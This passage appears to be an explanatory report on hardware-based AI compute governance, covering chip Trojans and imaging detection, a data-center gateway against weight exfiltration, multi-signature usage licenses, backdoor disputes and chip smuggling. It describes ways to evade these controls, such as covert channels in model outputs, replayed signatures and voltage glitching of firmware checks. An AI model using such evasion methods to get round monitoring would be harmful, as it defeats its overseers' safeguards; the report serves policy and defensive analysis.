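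The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils for each layer of the chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one foundry employee with access to the layout file could swap a few gates, acting alone. Normal production would then copy the change onto every chip. The foundry could also alter the doping, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, without changing any visible shapes. The design company could look for such changes by comparing finished chips with its own layout. If the design company was colluding with the foundry, an outsider would have to make the comparison.

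An assembly company then packages the processor with its memory, and could substitute a different piece of silicon. An X-ray might reveal the substitute if its size or shape differed from the original's. If the genuine processor had received its private key before packaging, the substitute would fail attestation.

When the factory installs keys, it could keep copies. It could also register public keys for chips that don't exist, which would let someone pass off ordinary computers as AI chips. A witness who counted the chips could notice the extra keys.

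During shipping, a reseller could swap good chips for altered ones. An honest buyer could check the chips' attestations, but a buyer who wanted altered chips wouldn't report the swap. This is one reason to track chips after they leave the factory.

### Why an open design isn't enough

Chip companies keep most of their designs secret. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* points out that users of commercial trusted execution environments therefore have to trust the maker's claims about them. Publishing a design lets outsiders search it for mistakes and backdoors.

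Independent review still seems uncommon. Security researchers told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Intel said its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024.

Even a flawless published design describes only what the chip should be, so someone also has to check that the layout matches the design and that the silicon matches the layout. A reviewer could check the layout by rerunning the software that produced it, but Baker and colleagues warn that the software may give a different result each time. Designing a modern chip can also take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The reviewer could instead work out the circuit from images of the chip, as companies already do when investigating failures or patent disputes.

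Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a well-hidden Trojan in the silicon. If the secret number in the license example were 128 bits long, trying every possible value at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

Measuring a chip's power use is another way to look for hidden circuits. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) calls for external tests that work without knowledge of the design. It acknowledges that such tests locate hidden circuits less precisely than imaging and may need larger samples to limit false alarms. A few altered gates among an H100's 80 billion transistors would hardly affect its power use. If every chip had the same Trojan, comparing the chips wouldn't reveal it either.

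### What imaging can find

The best public evidence on imaging began with *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They used an electron microscope to image four chips made with successively newer processes, with nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers (nm). The researchers altered the design files instead of manufacturing altered chips, then tested whether software could find where the chips and files no longer matched.

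Some of the changes were swaps between standard cells, the small ready-made groups of transistors that perform functions such as inverting a signal. Dorschel and colleagues analyzed the same images with a new method in 2026. The table compares the results for these swaps.

| Process | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
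| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method missed half the swaps on the newest chip. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggested in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find them. The 2026 method, which Becker also worked on, found them by comparing the positions of vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. It combined up to 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise, but on the 65 nm chip it often mistook bright specks for vias.

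The perfect score in 2026 overstates how well the method would detect a careful attack, because the 2023 team had chosen its swaps at random and a careful attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells on the 28 nm chip with different functions but identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the 65 nm chip had none. Most of these pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes on a signal and one that inverts it. In tests, even the researchers' new method missed most swaps within the five pairs.

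To show what such a swap could do, the researchers altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Changing two cells in the 28 nm version made the processor give every program full privileges. A program could then bypass secure boot and read secret keys. On an AI chip, this could defeat usage licenses, attestations and location tests all at once. They did not manufacture the altered processor. They note that this Trojan would become obvious once a program used privileges it shouldn't have, and that one with a secret trigger would need many more swaps.

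Designers can avoid using the cells that look alike. On the 28 nm chip, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker would then have to make swaps that inspectors could see. But this protects only against swapped cells. The study assumed the design was trustworthy and did not test for changes to the doping. Special imaging can reveal some doping changes, but would be expensive for a whole chip.

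None of these experiments involved an AI accelerator. The H100's process is several generations newer than 28 nm, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to distinguish as they shrink. On their scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), pairs of cells averaged 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.50 on the 28 nm chip. Their expectation is plausible, but the 28 nm result comes from only one set of cells. A chip as large as the H100 could also produce too many false alarms to manage. There seems to be no published detection rate for a chip this advanced, so a regulator shouldn't assume that imaging would find a well-chosen change.

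### Choosing chips to destroy

This kind of imaging destroys the chip, because technicians have to grind or etch it away to expose the circuit. Detailed X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact, but so far it needs a particle accelerator. Inspectors therefore rely on a random sample. By the sampling formula used for tampering, they would need to image about 300 chips for a 95% chance of catching a change present in 1% of all the chips. At $31,000 each, 300 H100s would cost $9.3 million, not including the imaging.

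Inspectors would need to examine far fewer chips if the change was in the masks, because every chip made from those masks would have it. To alter only some chips, the foundry would probably need a second set of masks. Masks for advanced chips are expensive, although a state might consider them worth the price.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by exposing a different layer on each of several copies, or by imaging only the security component. The second option suits a license check located in one part of the chip. But Petrie's embedded off-switches are spread across the chip, which makes them harder for an owner to bypass but also means inspectors would have to image most of the chip.

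A separate guarantee processor would be easier to check than the accelerator because it would be smaller. Its maker could also use an older manufacturing process, on which imaging works better, if the processor could still keep up with the accelerator.

The manufacturer must not choose which chips are inspected. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on a forum run by the cryptocurrency research organization Flashbots, suggests publicly registering every chip in a batch, then shuffling the batch with random numbers that anyone can verify. The organizers could include some deliberately altered chips to test whether the laboratory finds them.

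The post also points out that a half-destroyed chip can't prove its identity, so a dishonest laboratory could take apart a different chip and accuse the manufacturer of adding a Trojan. Representatives of both sides could prevent this by checking the chip's attestation just before the work begins and watching until it ends.

### Witnessed key installation

Even if a chip generates its own private key, the maker could discover the key by tampering with the chip's random number generator. For example, the maker could limit the generator to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) different keys, which would still look random to everyone else. The maker could then try them all to find the one that matches the chip's public key.

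Witnesses at the factory could confirm that only public keys leave the chips and that the registry lists one for each chip. They couldn't see how a chip chose its key, so inspectors would also need to check the key generator's design and image samples of it. The witnesses could supply random numbers for the chip to mix into its key, but they would still need proof that the chip had used them.

Baker and colleagues list generating keys securely as an open challenge when neither the designer nor the manufacturer is trusted. The designer would normally also keep the power to sign firmware updates, and Baker and colleagues say other parties would need a way to revoke its signing key. This raises the wider question of who controls such keys after the chip is sold.

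### Chips from several makers

Another approach is to avoid relying on any one maker. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) is about how to build highly secure cryptographic hardware from untrusted components. A FlexHEG could apply this idea with two guarantee processors from different makers, both of which must approve a job, so that a backdoor in one would not be enough to run a forbidden job.

However, either maker could stop the accelerator by having its processor refuse every job. The arrangement would also fail if the makers colluded, or if the accelerator had a hidden connection that bypassed both processors.

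### Distrust between rival states

Research on hardware Trojans often assumes an honest designer and a possibly dishonest manufacturer, but rival states may trust neither. *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a supply-chain study published by Cyberagentur, Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, devotes a chapter to an untrusted design house and foundry.

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs, and both use chips that an American company designed. China might worry that the chips contain a hidden way to spy on its data centers or shut them down. It might also suspect that the US government had ordered exempt chips for itself, which could look the same and pass the same attestations without enforcing the limit. The mechanism could then work perfectly on exported chips and still leave the United States unrestricted. The United States would have the same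 worries about Chinese chips.

Approved firmware fingerprints pose a similar problem, because the designer normally supplies them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides generate the fingerprints together by simulating a correct startup.

To detect exempt chips, the random sample would have to include chips from the maker's own country. Chinese inspectors would need to choose chips from American data centers, perhaps including military ones, and take them apart. This would also expose the design to a competitor. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification authorities and ways to share data without revealing trade secrets, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. A neutral laboratory could keep the design confidential by reporting only whether a chip matched it. But both states would have to trust the laboratory, and it could not examine chips the maker had kept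 secret.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't yet verify rules on data-center computing but probably could after five years of serious effort. One of its schemes combines simple, single-purpose verification hardware with a data center that both sides have checked. The states would still have to agree on that hardware, but it would be much easier to inspect than an accelerator.

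### Monitoring traffic outside the chip

In their June 2026 paper, Cankaya and colleagues propose a system that records the data entering and leaving a data center, without relying on the AI chips or needing a processor that both sides trust. The system is meant to keep the owner from smuggling the results of a hidden job out of the building.

All outside connections would pass through a gateway, and checking would work as follows:

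1. The gateway overwrites details that the sender could use to hide information, such as the numbers that identify a connection.
2. It holds each packet of data briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing reveals as little as possible.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. The owner stores the contents.
4. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes, and the owner sends the matching contents to a secure facility.
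5. The facility repeats the declared computation to see whether it produces the same results. The verifier doesn't see the owner's data.

Each side supplies some of the gateway's processors and checks the other's using optical splitters, which divert part of the light in one fiber into another. For example, the owner can confirm that only correct hashes reach the verifier. The two sides also jointly generate the random numbers for the first step. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them, so neither side controls the result.

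The main results are estimates of how much information could still leak, and the largest leak is through AI models' answers to customers. Repeating a model's calculations can give slightly different results, so the check has to allow small differences, and the owner could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out the 200 GB of weights in a 100-billion-parameter model in about 11 hours. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage.

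An owner could also send signals by cutting off answers and blaming hardware failures. At normal failure rates, this would leak only about 1 kbit a day, so the same weights would take millions of years to send. But a 1,000-word answer (6 kB) could get out in about 48 days, which the owner might accept if it explained how to break into an important computer system.

The researchers have only simulated the gateway in software. The simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, or 1/2,500 of a typical 100 Gbit/s connection, but other teams have built similar filters that run at full speed. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The system requires physical monitoring to rule out other ways of sending data, such as hidden radios or signals over power lines.

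The gateway supplies evidence but does not stop the chips from running. An owner could finish a forbidden training run and use the model inside the building before the verifier found anything suspicious. Monitoring the connections between servers could provide more direct evidence of training, but a tap recording 100 GB/s would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record samples or analyze the data immediately. With either method, the verifier could respond to a violation by refusing to renew usage licenses, but this would again depend on a mechanism inside the chips that the verifier may not trust.

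## Who holds the keys and can change the rules

Anyone with the right signing key can run a chip, even if the chip has no flaws and nobody has opened its enclosure. Usage licenses reduce the need for inspectors to look for violations, but they require everyone to trust whoever signs them. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that violators may forge licenses and call for secure key management. Even without forgery, the legitimate key holder may favor its friends, lose the key or sign under threat.

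### What each key controls

| Key | What its holder can do | What a thief with a copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| License key | Let chips run, or stop them by not signing | Run licensed chips without permission |
| Firmware key | Replace the software that enforces the limit | Remove the limit, or disable the chips of owners who install a false update |
| Key for rule changes | Tighten or loosen the limits | Put weaker rules on chips the thief controls |

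A thief who copies a license-signing key can't use it to shut down someone else's data center, because the legitimate key holder can keep signing licenses for that data center. A firmware-signing key is more dangerous. If five governments share control of the licenses but the manufacturer alone signs the firmware, the manufacturer can release a version that doesn't require a license. In a FlexHEG, the rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so changing either must require the same signatures.

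*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building the key holder's public key into the chip's circuits, where no firmware update can change it. But if someone steals the matching private key, nobody can replace the public key on chips already sold.

### Choosing a key holder

The manufacturer is the easiest choice to hold the keys because it already signs firmware and knows which chips it made. But it profits from sales, so it has a reason to be lenient with large customers, and its government can order it to sign or to refuse to sign.

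A government can investigate applicants and prosecute people who cheat. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which each chip needs a license from the government of the country where it is supposed to operate. They think this could help prevent malicious use, but would also give that government much more power over individual users.

Foreign buyers have more to fear if the exporting country holds the key. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares them to countries buying the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered purchases, partly over concerns about US control through the plane's software.

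An international body would be less likely to favor one country, but it would have to make decisions quickly, and its staff would still be subject to some government's laws. Aarne and Petrie expect that FlexHEGs will need such a body anyway, to agree on a design and oversee production. Giving it the license key as well would concentrate a lot of power in one organization.

The type of permission also affects how much damage a bad key holder can do. Petrie and colleagues point out that a rule that applies to everyone makes it hard to single out one company, while a license can target a particular device or owner. A key holder can use licenses against political opponents as well as smugglers.

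### How many signatures to require

Several parties can share control by requiring more than one signature. If there are n key holders and a chip needs k signatures, any k holders can unlock it. Halting the chip takes n − k + 1 refusals, because that leaves fewer than k holders willing to sign.

The table compares three choices for five key holders. It assumes that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, that each holder has a 5% chance of being unable to sign a given renewal, and that these events are independent.

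| Signatures required | Holders who can unlock chips | Refusals that halt chips | Chance that thieves get enough keys in a year | Chance that a renewal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

With weekly licenses, the 5-of-5 system would fail in about 12 weeks a year, and the 3-of-5 system about once in 17 years. The 5% figures are only illustrative, but whatever the real figures are, requiring more signatures makes unauthorized use harder and shutdowns easier.

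The assumption that the key holders are independent matters more. If all five keep their keys in the same model of security module, one flaw could expose every key. If three of the five are close allies, they can control a 3-of-5 system as if they held a single key.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having chips accept a license from any one of several major states. A chip would then stop only if all of them refused, which protects owners from abuse. However, an owner would need approval from only the most lenient state.

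Holders can also share a single key without any of them having all of it. In the simplest scheme, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses a graph's vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the key, but any two holders can draw the line and find it. To require three holders, the scheme uses a parabola instead, because it takes three points to determine one.

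Reassembling the key in one place would make it easier to steal. Some schemes instead have holders combine partial signatures into one ordinary signature, which the chip checks. When a holder leaves, the others can issue new shares without changing the chip, but former holders who kept enough old shares between them could still sign.

### Voting on new rules

The right number of signatures differs for licenses and rule changes, because a chip stops when key holders refuse to sign its license, whereas refusing to sign a rule change leaves the old rule in force, at least until it expires.

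In Aarne and Petrie's basic design for a treaty, a new set of rules needs the signature of every approver. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs. Each set expires after a period such as three months, but a majority can extend it if the approvers can't agree on a replacement. With five approvers, any one could block new rules, but three would have to refuse an extension to stop the chips.

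Without extensions, one state could force concessions from the others by refusing to sign anything. The danger would be greatest if that state had secretly found a way around the limit, because it could keep using its own chips while everyone else's shut down.

Extensions can also be abused. Suppose all five approvers agree to a stricter rule, but a single approver's signature is enough to extend the old one. An approver could then secretly extend the old rule in its own data centers, and the chips there could not detect that a stricter one existed. Requiring a majority to sign extensions makes this harder, because the approver would need two accomplices.

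Unanimity also gives the most control to whichever approver worries least about AI, since no rule can be stricter than that approver will accept. Letting a supermajority change the rules would avoid this, but a major state might reject that arrangement because the others could outvote it. If a change requires k of n votes, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it alone, not n − k as Aarne and Petrie say. For example, if a change requires 7 of 10 votes, a state with 3 can't stop the other 7, so it needs 4.

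### A weekly signature for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed shared control in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies all provide signatures every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military affiliation.

The same signatures would work on every device, so the three bodies couldn't practically let one data center run without letting them all run. Buterin wants this because governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, and he considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. The hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter, so that approvals would be public.

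He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years in an emergency. He would turn to this only if legal liability for harm proved too weak, and he admits that the plan has gaps and would only buy time.

The all-or-nothing design protects companies and countries from being singled out, but it makes the system useless against smuggling, because a smuggled chip could use the same public signatures as a lawful one.

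A signature that works on every chip can't contain each chip's nonce, which also makes old signatures harder to reject. If a chip only checks that each signature is newer than the last one it used, an owner could keep chips in storage for 20 weeks, save the signatures issued in that time, and use them after a pause began. With those signatures, ten thousand H100s running at 40% utilization could perform about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A trustworthy clock in each chip would prevent this, but it would have to keep running while the chip was off.

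Requiring all three signatures makes theft harder but outages more likely. If each body failed to sign one week in a thousand, the chance of at least one worldwide shutdown in a year would be about 14%. The bodies could reduce this risk by signing early, but a pause would then take longer to start.

### Stolen and lost keys

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends guarding against the theft of a license key by requiring several parties to cooperate, keeping keys in certified security modules, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys limit the damage from a theft, but it could still be large. If each key covered 50,000 H100s, a thief with one key and all the chips in that batch could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days at 40% utilization. When the public key is part of the circuit, each new batch would also need at least one new manufacturing mask.

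Nvidia has already lost control of some signing keys. In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into its network and stole employee credentials and internal files. The group leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals used the certificates to make malware look like Nvidia's software.

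Attackers could use the certificates to make Windows trust their software, but not to make a GPU accept false firmware, which requires a different key. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained that key, so the theft doesn't show that anyone could have unlocked licensed AI chips or forged attestations. But a leading chipmaker did fail to protect valuable keys, and the certificates' expiry dates are useless if the device checking the signature ignores them. The group also demanded that Nvidia remove an existing hardware limit, its restriction on cryptocurrency mining.

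Replacing a stolen key is difficult when honest users depend on it. Blocking the old certificates in Windows risked blocking genuine old drivers too. Similarly, if a regulator made chips reject a stolen license key, chips in lawful use would need a new public key before their current licenses ran out.

If every copy of the license key were destroyed, the chips would eventually stop and nobody could restart them. The paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, but each backup gives thieves another target. Splitting the key into shares helps protect against both loss and theft. A 3-of-5 system can lose two shares and keep working, while a thief who finds one share can't sign anything. In a 5-of-5 system without backups, losing one share would eventually stop every chip for good.

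### Pressure on the key holders

A government can force a key holder to sign instead of stealing the key. Placing key holders in different countries makes this harder, since no single government can arrest them all. It protects less well against forced refusals. In a 5-of-5 system, where all five holders must sign, a government that can pressure one holder into refusing can stop every chip.

A public record of every license would help reveal secret exemptions if chips rejected licenses missing from the record. It wouldn't show whether someone had signed a license under pressure.

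An authority can also become corrupt without outside pressure, for example by refusing licenses to critics or to the competitors of a favored company. The permanent basic rules described earlier for FlexHEGs would limit the harm by always allowing small clusters to run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that permission for certain approved work, such as running models that have passed safety checks, should also be permanent. A corrupt authority could still stop a large training run, but it couldn't stop everything an owner does.

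*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) suggests giving the people affected by an AI agent a vote on whether it gets a license. Supporters and objectors spend a special currency, and the system scores each side by adding the square roots of the individual contributions and squaring the total. Five supporters who spend 4 units each get (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 points, while a single objector who spends 36 units gets 36. The supporters win even though they spent only 20 units in total, because there are more of them.

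The vote can't raise the agent's computing power above a separately certified safety ceiling. Chandra and colleagues designed the system for agents whose harm is reversible. They exclude catastrophic risks, so the system wouldn't suit a treaty on frontier training. The vote binds the key holder only if they can't sign without it.

### Outages and emergency overrides

Lawful chips also stop if the authority loses power, runs out of money or comes under attack. The backup delivery routes described earlier help with a broken connection, but not if nobody can sign.

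The harm to lawful users depends on which chips need licenses. Nvidia points out that its GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. A limit on data-center AI chips wouldn't stop these machines directly, but it could stop a cloud service that a hospital relies on. Letting approved models run at all times would protect many such services without letting developers resume large training runs.

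An emergency override would be useful, but a secret code that unlocks chips indefinitely would defeat the limit. Its owner could sell it, a government could demand it, and it would work whether or not there was a real emergency.

A limited override is safer. For example, a chip could allow one extra week of use, then no more until it received a genuine license. This effectively makes every license a week longer, so a designer has to count the extra week when choosing the license length. For 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization, that week would allow about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over the lowest training cap in the plans compared earlier. If the chips ran at 1% of normal speed during that week, it would allow only 2.4 × 10²² FLOP.

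As with used licenses, the chip would need a record of the override that its owner couldn't reset. Alternatively, a second group of key holders could sign emergency licenses. This would preserve the limit if the group were trustworthy, but it would create a second set of keys to steal and a second group to pressure.

### The dispute over backdoors

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China weeks earlier. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could report their location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors.

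Nvidia set out its position in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) attributes to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber argues that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure and help hackers. He compares it to a car dealership keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. He also cites the failure of the Clipper chip.

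His argument is strong against a secret switch controlled by one party, but weaker against a published system that requires several signatures, because a thief would have to steal several keys. Sharing the keys still leaves the risk of an outage, and requiring every holder to sign increases it. Lennart Heim, a researcher who has supported governing AI through computing power, also urged caution about on-chip mechanisms in a 2024 essay, warning that attackers might get around them and that they could introduce new vulnerabilities.

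In his statement, Reber accepts optional software that the user controls. Nvidia's location feature initially fit that description. TRT World reported that it would be an update customers could choose to install, although China's regulator had questioned whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. In November 2026, Nvidia decided to require its monitoring service for some overseas cloud companies, which makes it harder to call the software optional, even though it still can't shut down a chip.

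CAIS Action Fund replies that timing-based location checks are not a backdoor, a kill switch or spyware, because they don't provide hidden access, stop chips or read customers' data. Companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CAIS Action Fund also says the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says the bill doesn't require them.

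These replies are persuasive about location reports, but they don't defend usage licenses, which are meant to stop chips. The main objections apply differently to the two mechanisms:

| Objection | Remote shutdown through licenses | Location reports |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful work could stop | Yes, if the key holder fails or refuses to sign | No, unless licenses depend on the reports |
| Another country gains power over the owner | Directly, over chips the owner already has | Indirectly, through investigations and future sales |
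| The owner loses privacy | Only if license requests include information about the owner | Yes, because they reveal roughly where the chips are |
| Attackers gain a new way in | Yes, through the license system and its keys | Yes, through the reporting software and its servers |

CAIS Action Fund also defends location checks by saying that the chip's owner would control the software. This makes the checks less intrusive but less useful, since an owner who smuggles chips could turn the software off. To prevent this, a regulator would have to take some control away from the owner, which brings back part of Nvidia's objection.

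Supporters see hardware checks as a way to reduce government intrusion. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that governments must currently choose between no oversight and oversight that sacrifices privacy. A chip that proved one fact could reveal less than an inspector with access to a company's records. This argument supports attestations better than it supports remote shutdown, which gives the key holder power no matter how little information it collects.

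CSIS worries that even limited tracking could make US chips less attractive. It notes that after the Clipper chip, European and Asian firms marketed alternatives by appealing to privacy and sovereignty. Foreign chipmakers could do the same with AI chips, and the limit would not apply to buyers who switched to chips without the mechanism.

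## Bringing enough chips under the limit

Even a perfect mechanism limits only the chips that carry it. Some chips will escape because companies sold them before the mechanism existed, because smugglers diverted them, or because their makers refused to take part. Others, such as gaming cards, will escape because the rules don't cover them.

### How much AI computing power exists

The earlier total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Koopmanschap and Barten call it a number of chips, but it seems to be an amount of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google has the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

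Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines this unit by comparing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with an H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Totals in this unit therefore differ from the number of physical chips, and the earlier figure of 0.5% for Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is only approximate.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the total by owner:

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
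|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI could name | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Smaller or unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |

These figures appear to describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments that add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, makers would have shipped another 22 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million.

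This growth helps a new mechanism cover a large share of computing power quickly. If every new chip carried it from now on and sales kept growing at the same rate, older chips would make up about 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. That 6% would still be tens of millions of H100-equivalents outside the limit, minus any that had worn out.

### Chips already sold

A government could reach much of the existing stock of AI chips through a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so a US law requiring these five to install a firmware update would have a large effect. But Nvidia couldn't supply the update for all of their chips, because Google and Amazon also design their own. Google's TPUs have the computing power of almost 4 million H100s.

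According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), developers have kept using previous chip generations for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A rule that applied only to generations newer than Hopper would have missed nearly all of these clusters.

### Smuggled chips

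C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Sellers bundled the chips into much larger contracts. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

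At about $31,000 per chip, these finds amount to fewer than 500 chips. They are good evidence that smuggling continues, but we can learn little from them about its scale, which C4ADS believes they almost certainly understate. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, enough to buy about 150,000 H100s. It found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but this doesn't show that the chips went there.

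Estimates of the total are much higher and very uncertain. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the period through 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Even Epoch AI's low estimate is more than three times what a single project would need to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest training cap in the plans compared earlier, within a year.

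Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes it harder to gather enough of them for a single large project. But Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data center. Buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to install a licensing update, so these chips will probably stay outside the limit until they fail.

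### Chips from makers outside the scheme

Huawei is the most important chipmaker that a US-led scheme would leave out. It shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 2.96 million for Nvidia, according to Voronoi. Although that was only about 3% of the quarter's total, a project that obtained all of those chips and ran them at 40% utilization could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months.

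The comparison may favor Huawei because it uses the chips' rated speed, which Epoch AI cautions may differ from real performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that China's domestically made chips tend to have many defects and that many developers share the supply. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

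Huawei matters more inside China. Epoch AI found that it had overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power by rated speed, after tighter US controls on the H20 interrupted Nvidia's official exports. This shows that cutting off one maker's chips can leave a larger share of a country's computing power beyond that maker's reach, though it doesn't establish that the controls caused Huawei's growth.

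Nobody outside China seems to know very precisely how much AI compute the country has. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.12 million H100-equivalents is based on sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates between 558,000 and 2.8 million, based on how much computing Chinese companies appear to use. The high figure assumes that only 20% of the chips' capacity is in use. If China joined a treaty and declared 1 million, inspectors could not tell from these estimates whether it had left out another million.

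### Gaming cards

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI accelerators, and Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude gaming cards and ordinary processors. These exclusions are reasonable for most frontier training today. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, exchanges data slowly with other cards and has only 24 GB of memory. At the 16 bytes per parameter used earlier, a developer would need at least 67 of these cards just to hold a 100-billion-parameter model during training.

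DiLoCo and similar methods make slow connections less of an obstacle to training, so excluding gaming cards may become harder to defend. But covering them would bring millions of gamers, students and small businesses under the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar warning from Puri that simply lowering compute thresholds to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

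### Four ways to add a mechanism

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add FlexHEG features to accelerators. The table lists their estimates, Petrie's timetable for a firmware license, and an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, for adding location checks.

| Change | Protection | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Produces signed records, but owners can run different software | No separate estimate | Fastest |
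| Firmware update | Can stop a chip, but relies on security the chip already has | Under $1 million for location checks | About six months to develop, and perhaps a year to deploy |
| Retrofitted parts | Add physical protection, but are easier to separate from the accelerator | 2–10 person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure | 1–3 years for the enclosure |
| New chip design | Strongest, because attackers have to alter the chip itself | No separate estimate | 3.7–7.9 years to replace older chips at the frontier |

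Firmware is the only quick option that could enforce a limit, but an owner may be able to defeat it with a physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the replacement firmware can pass the check.

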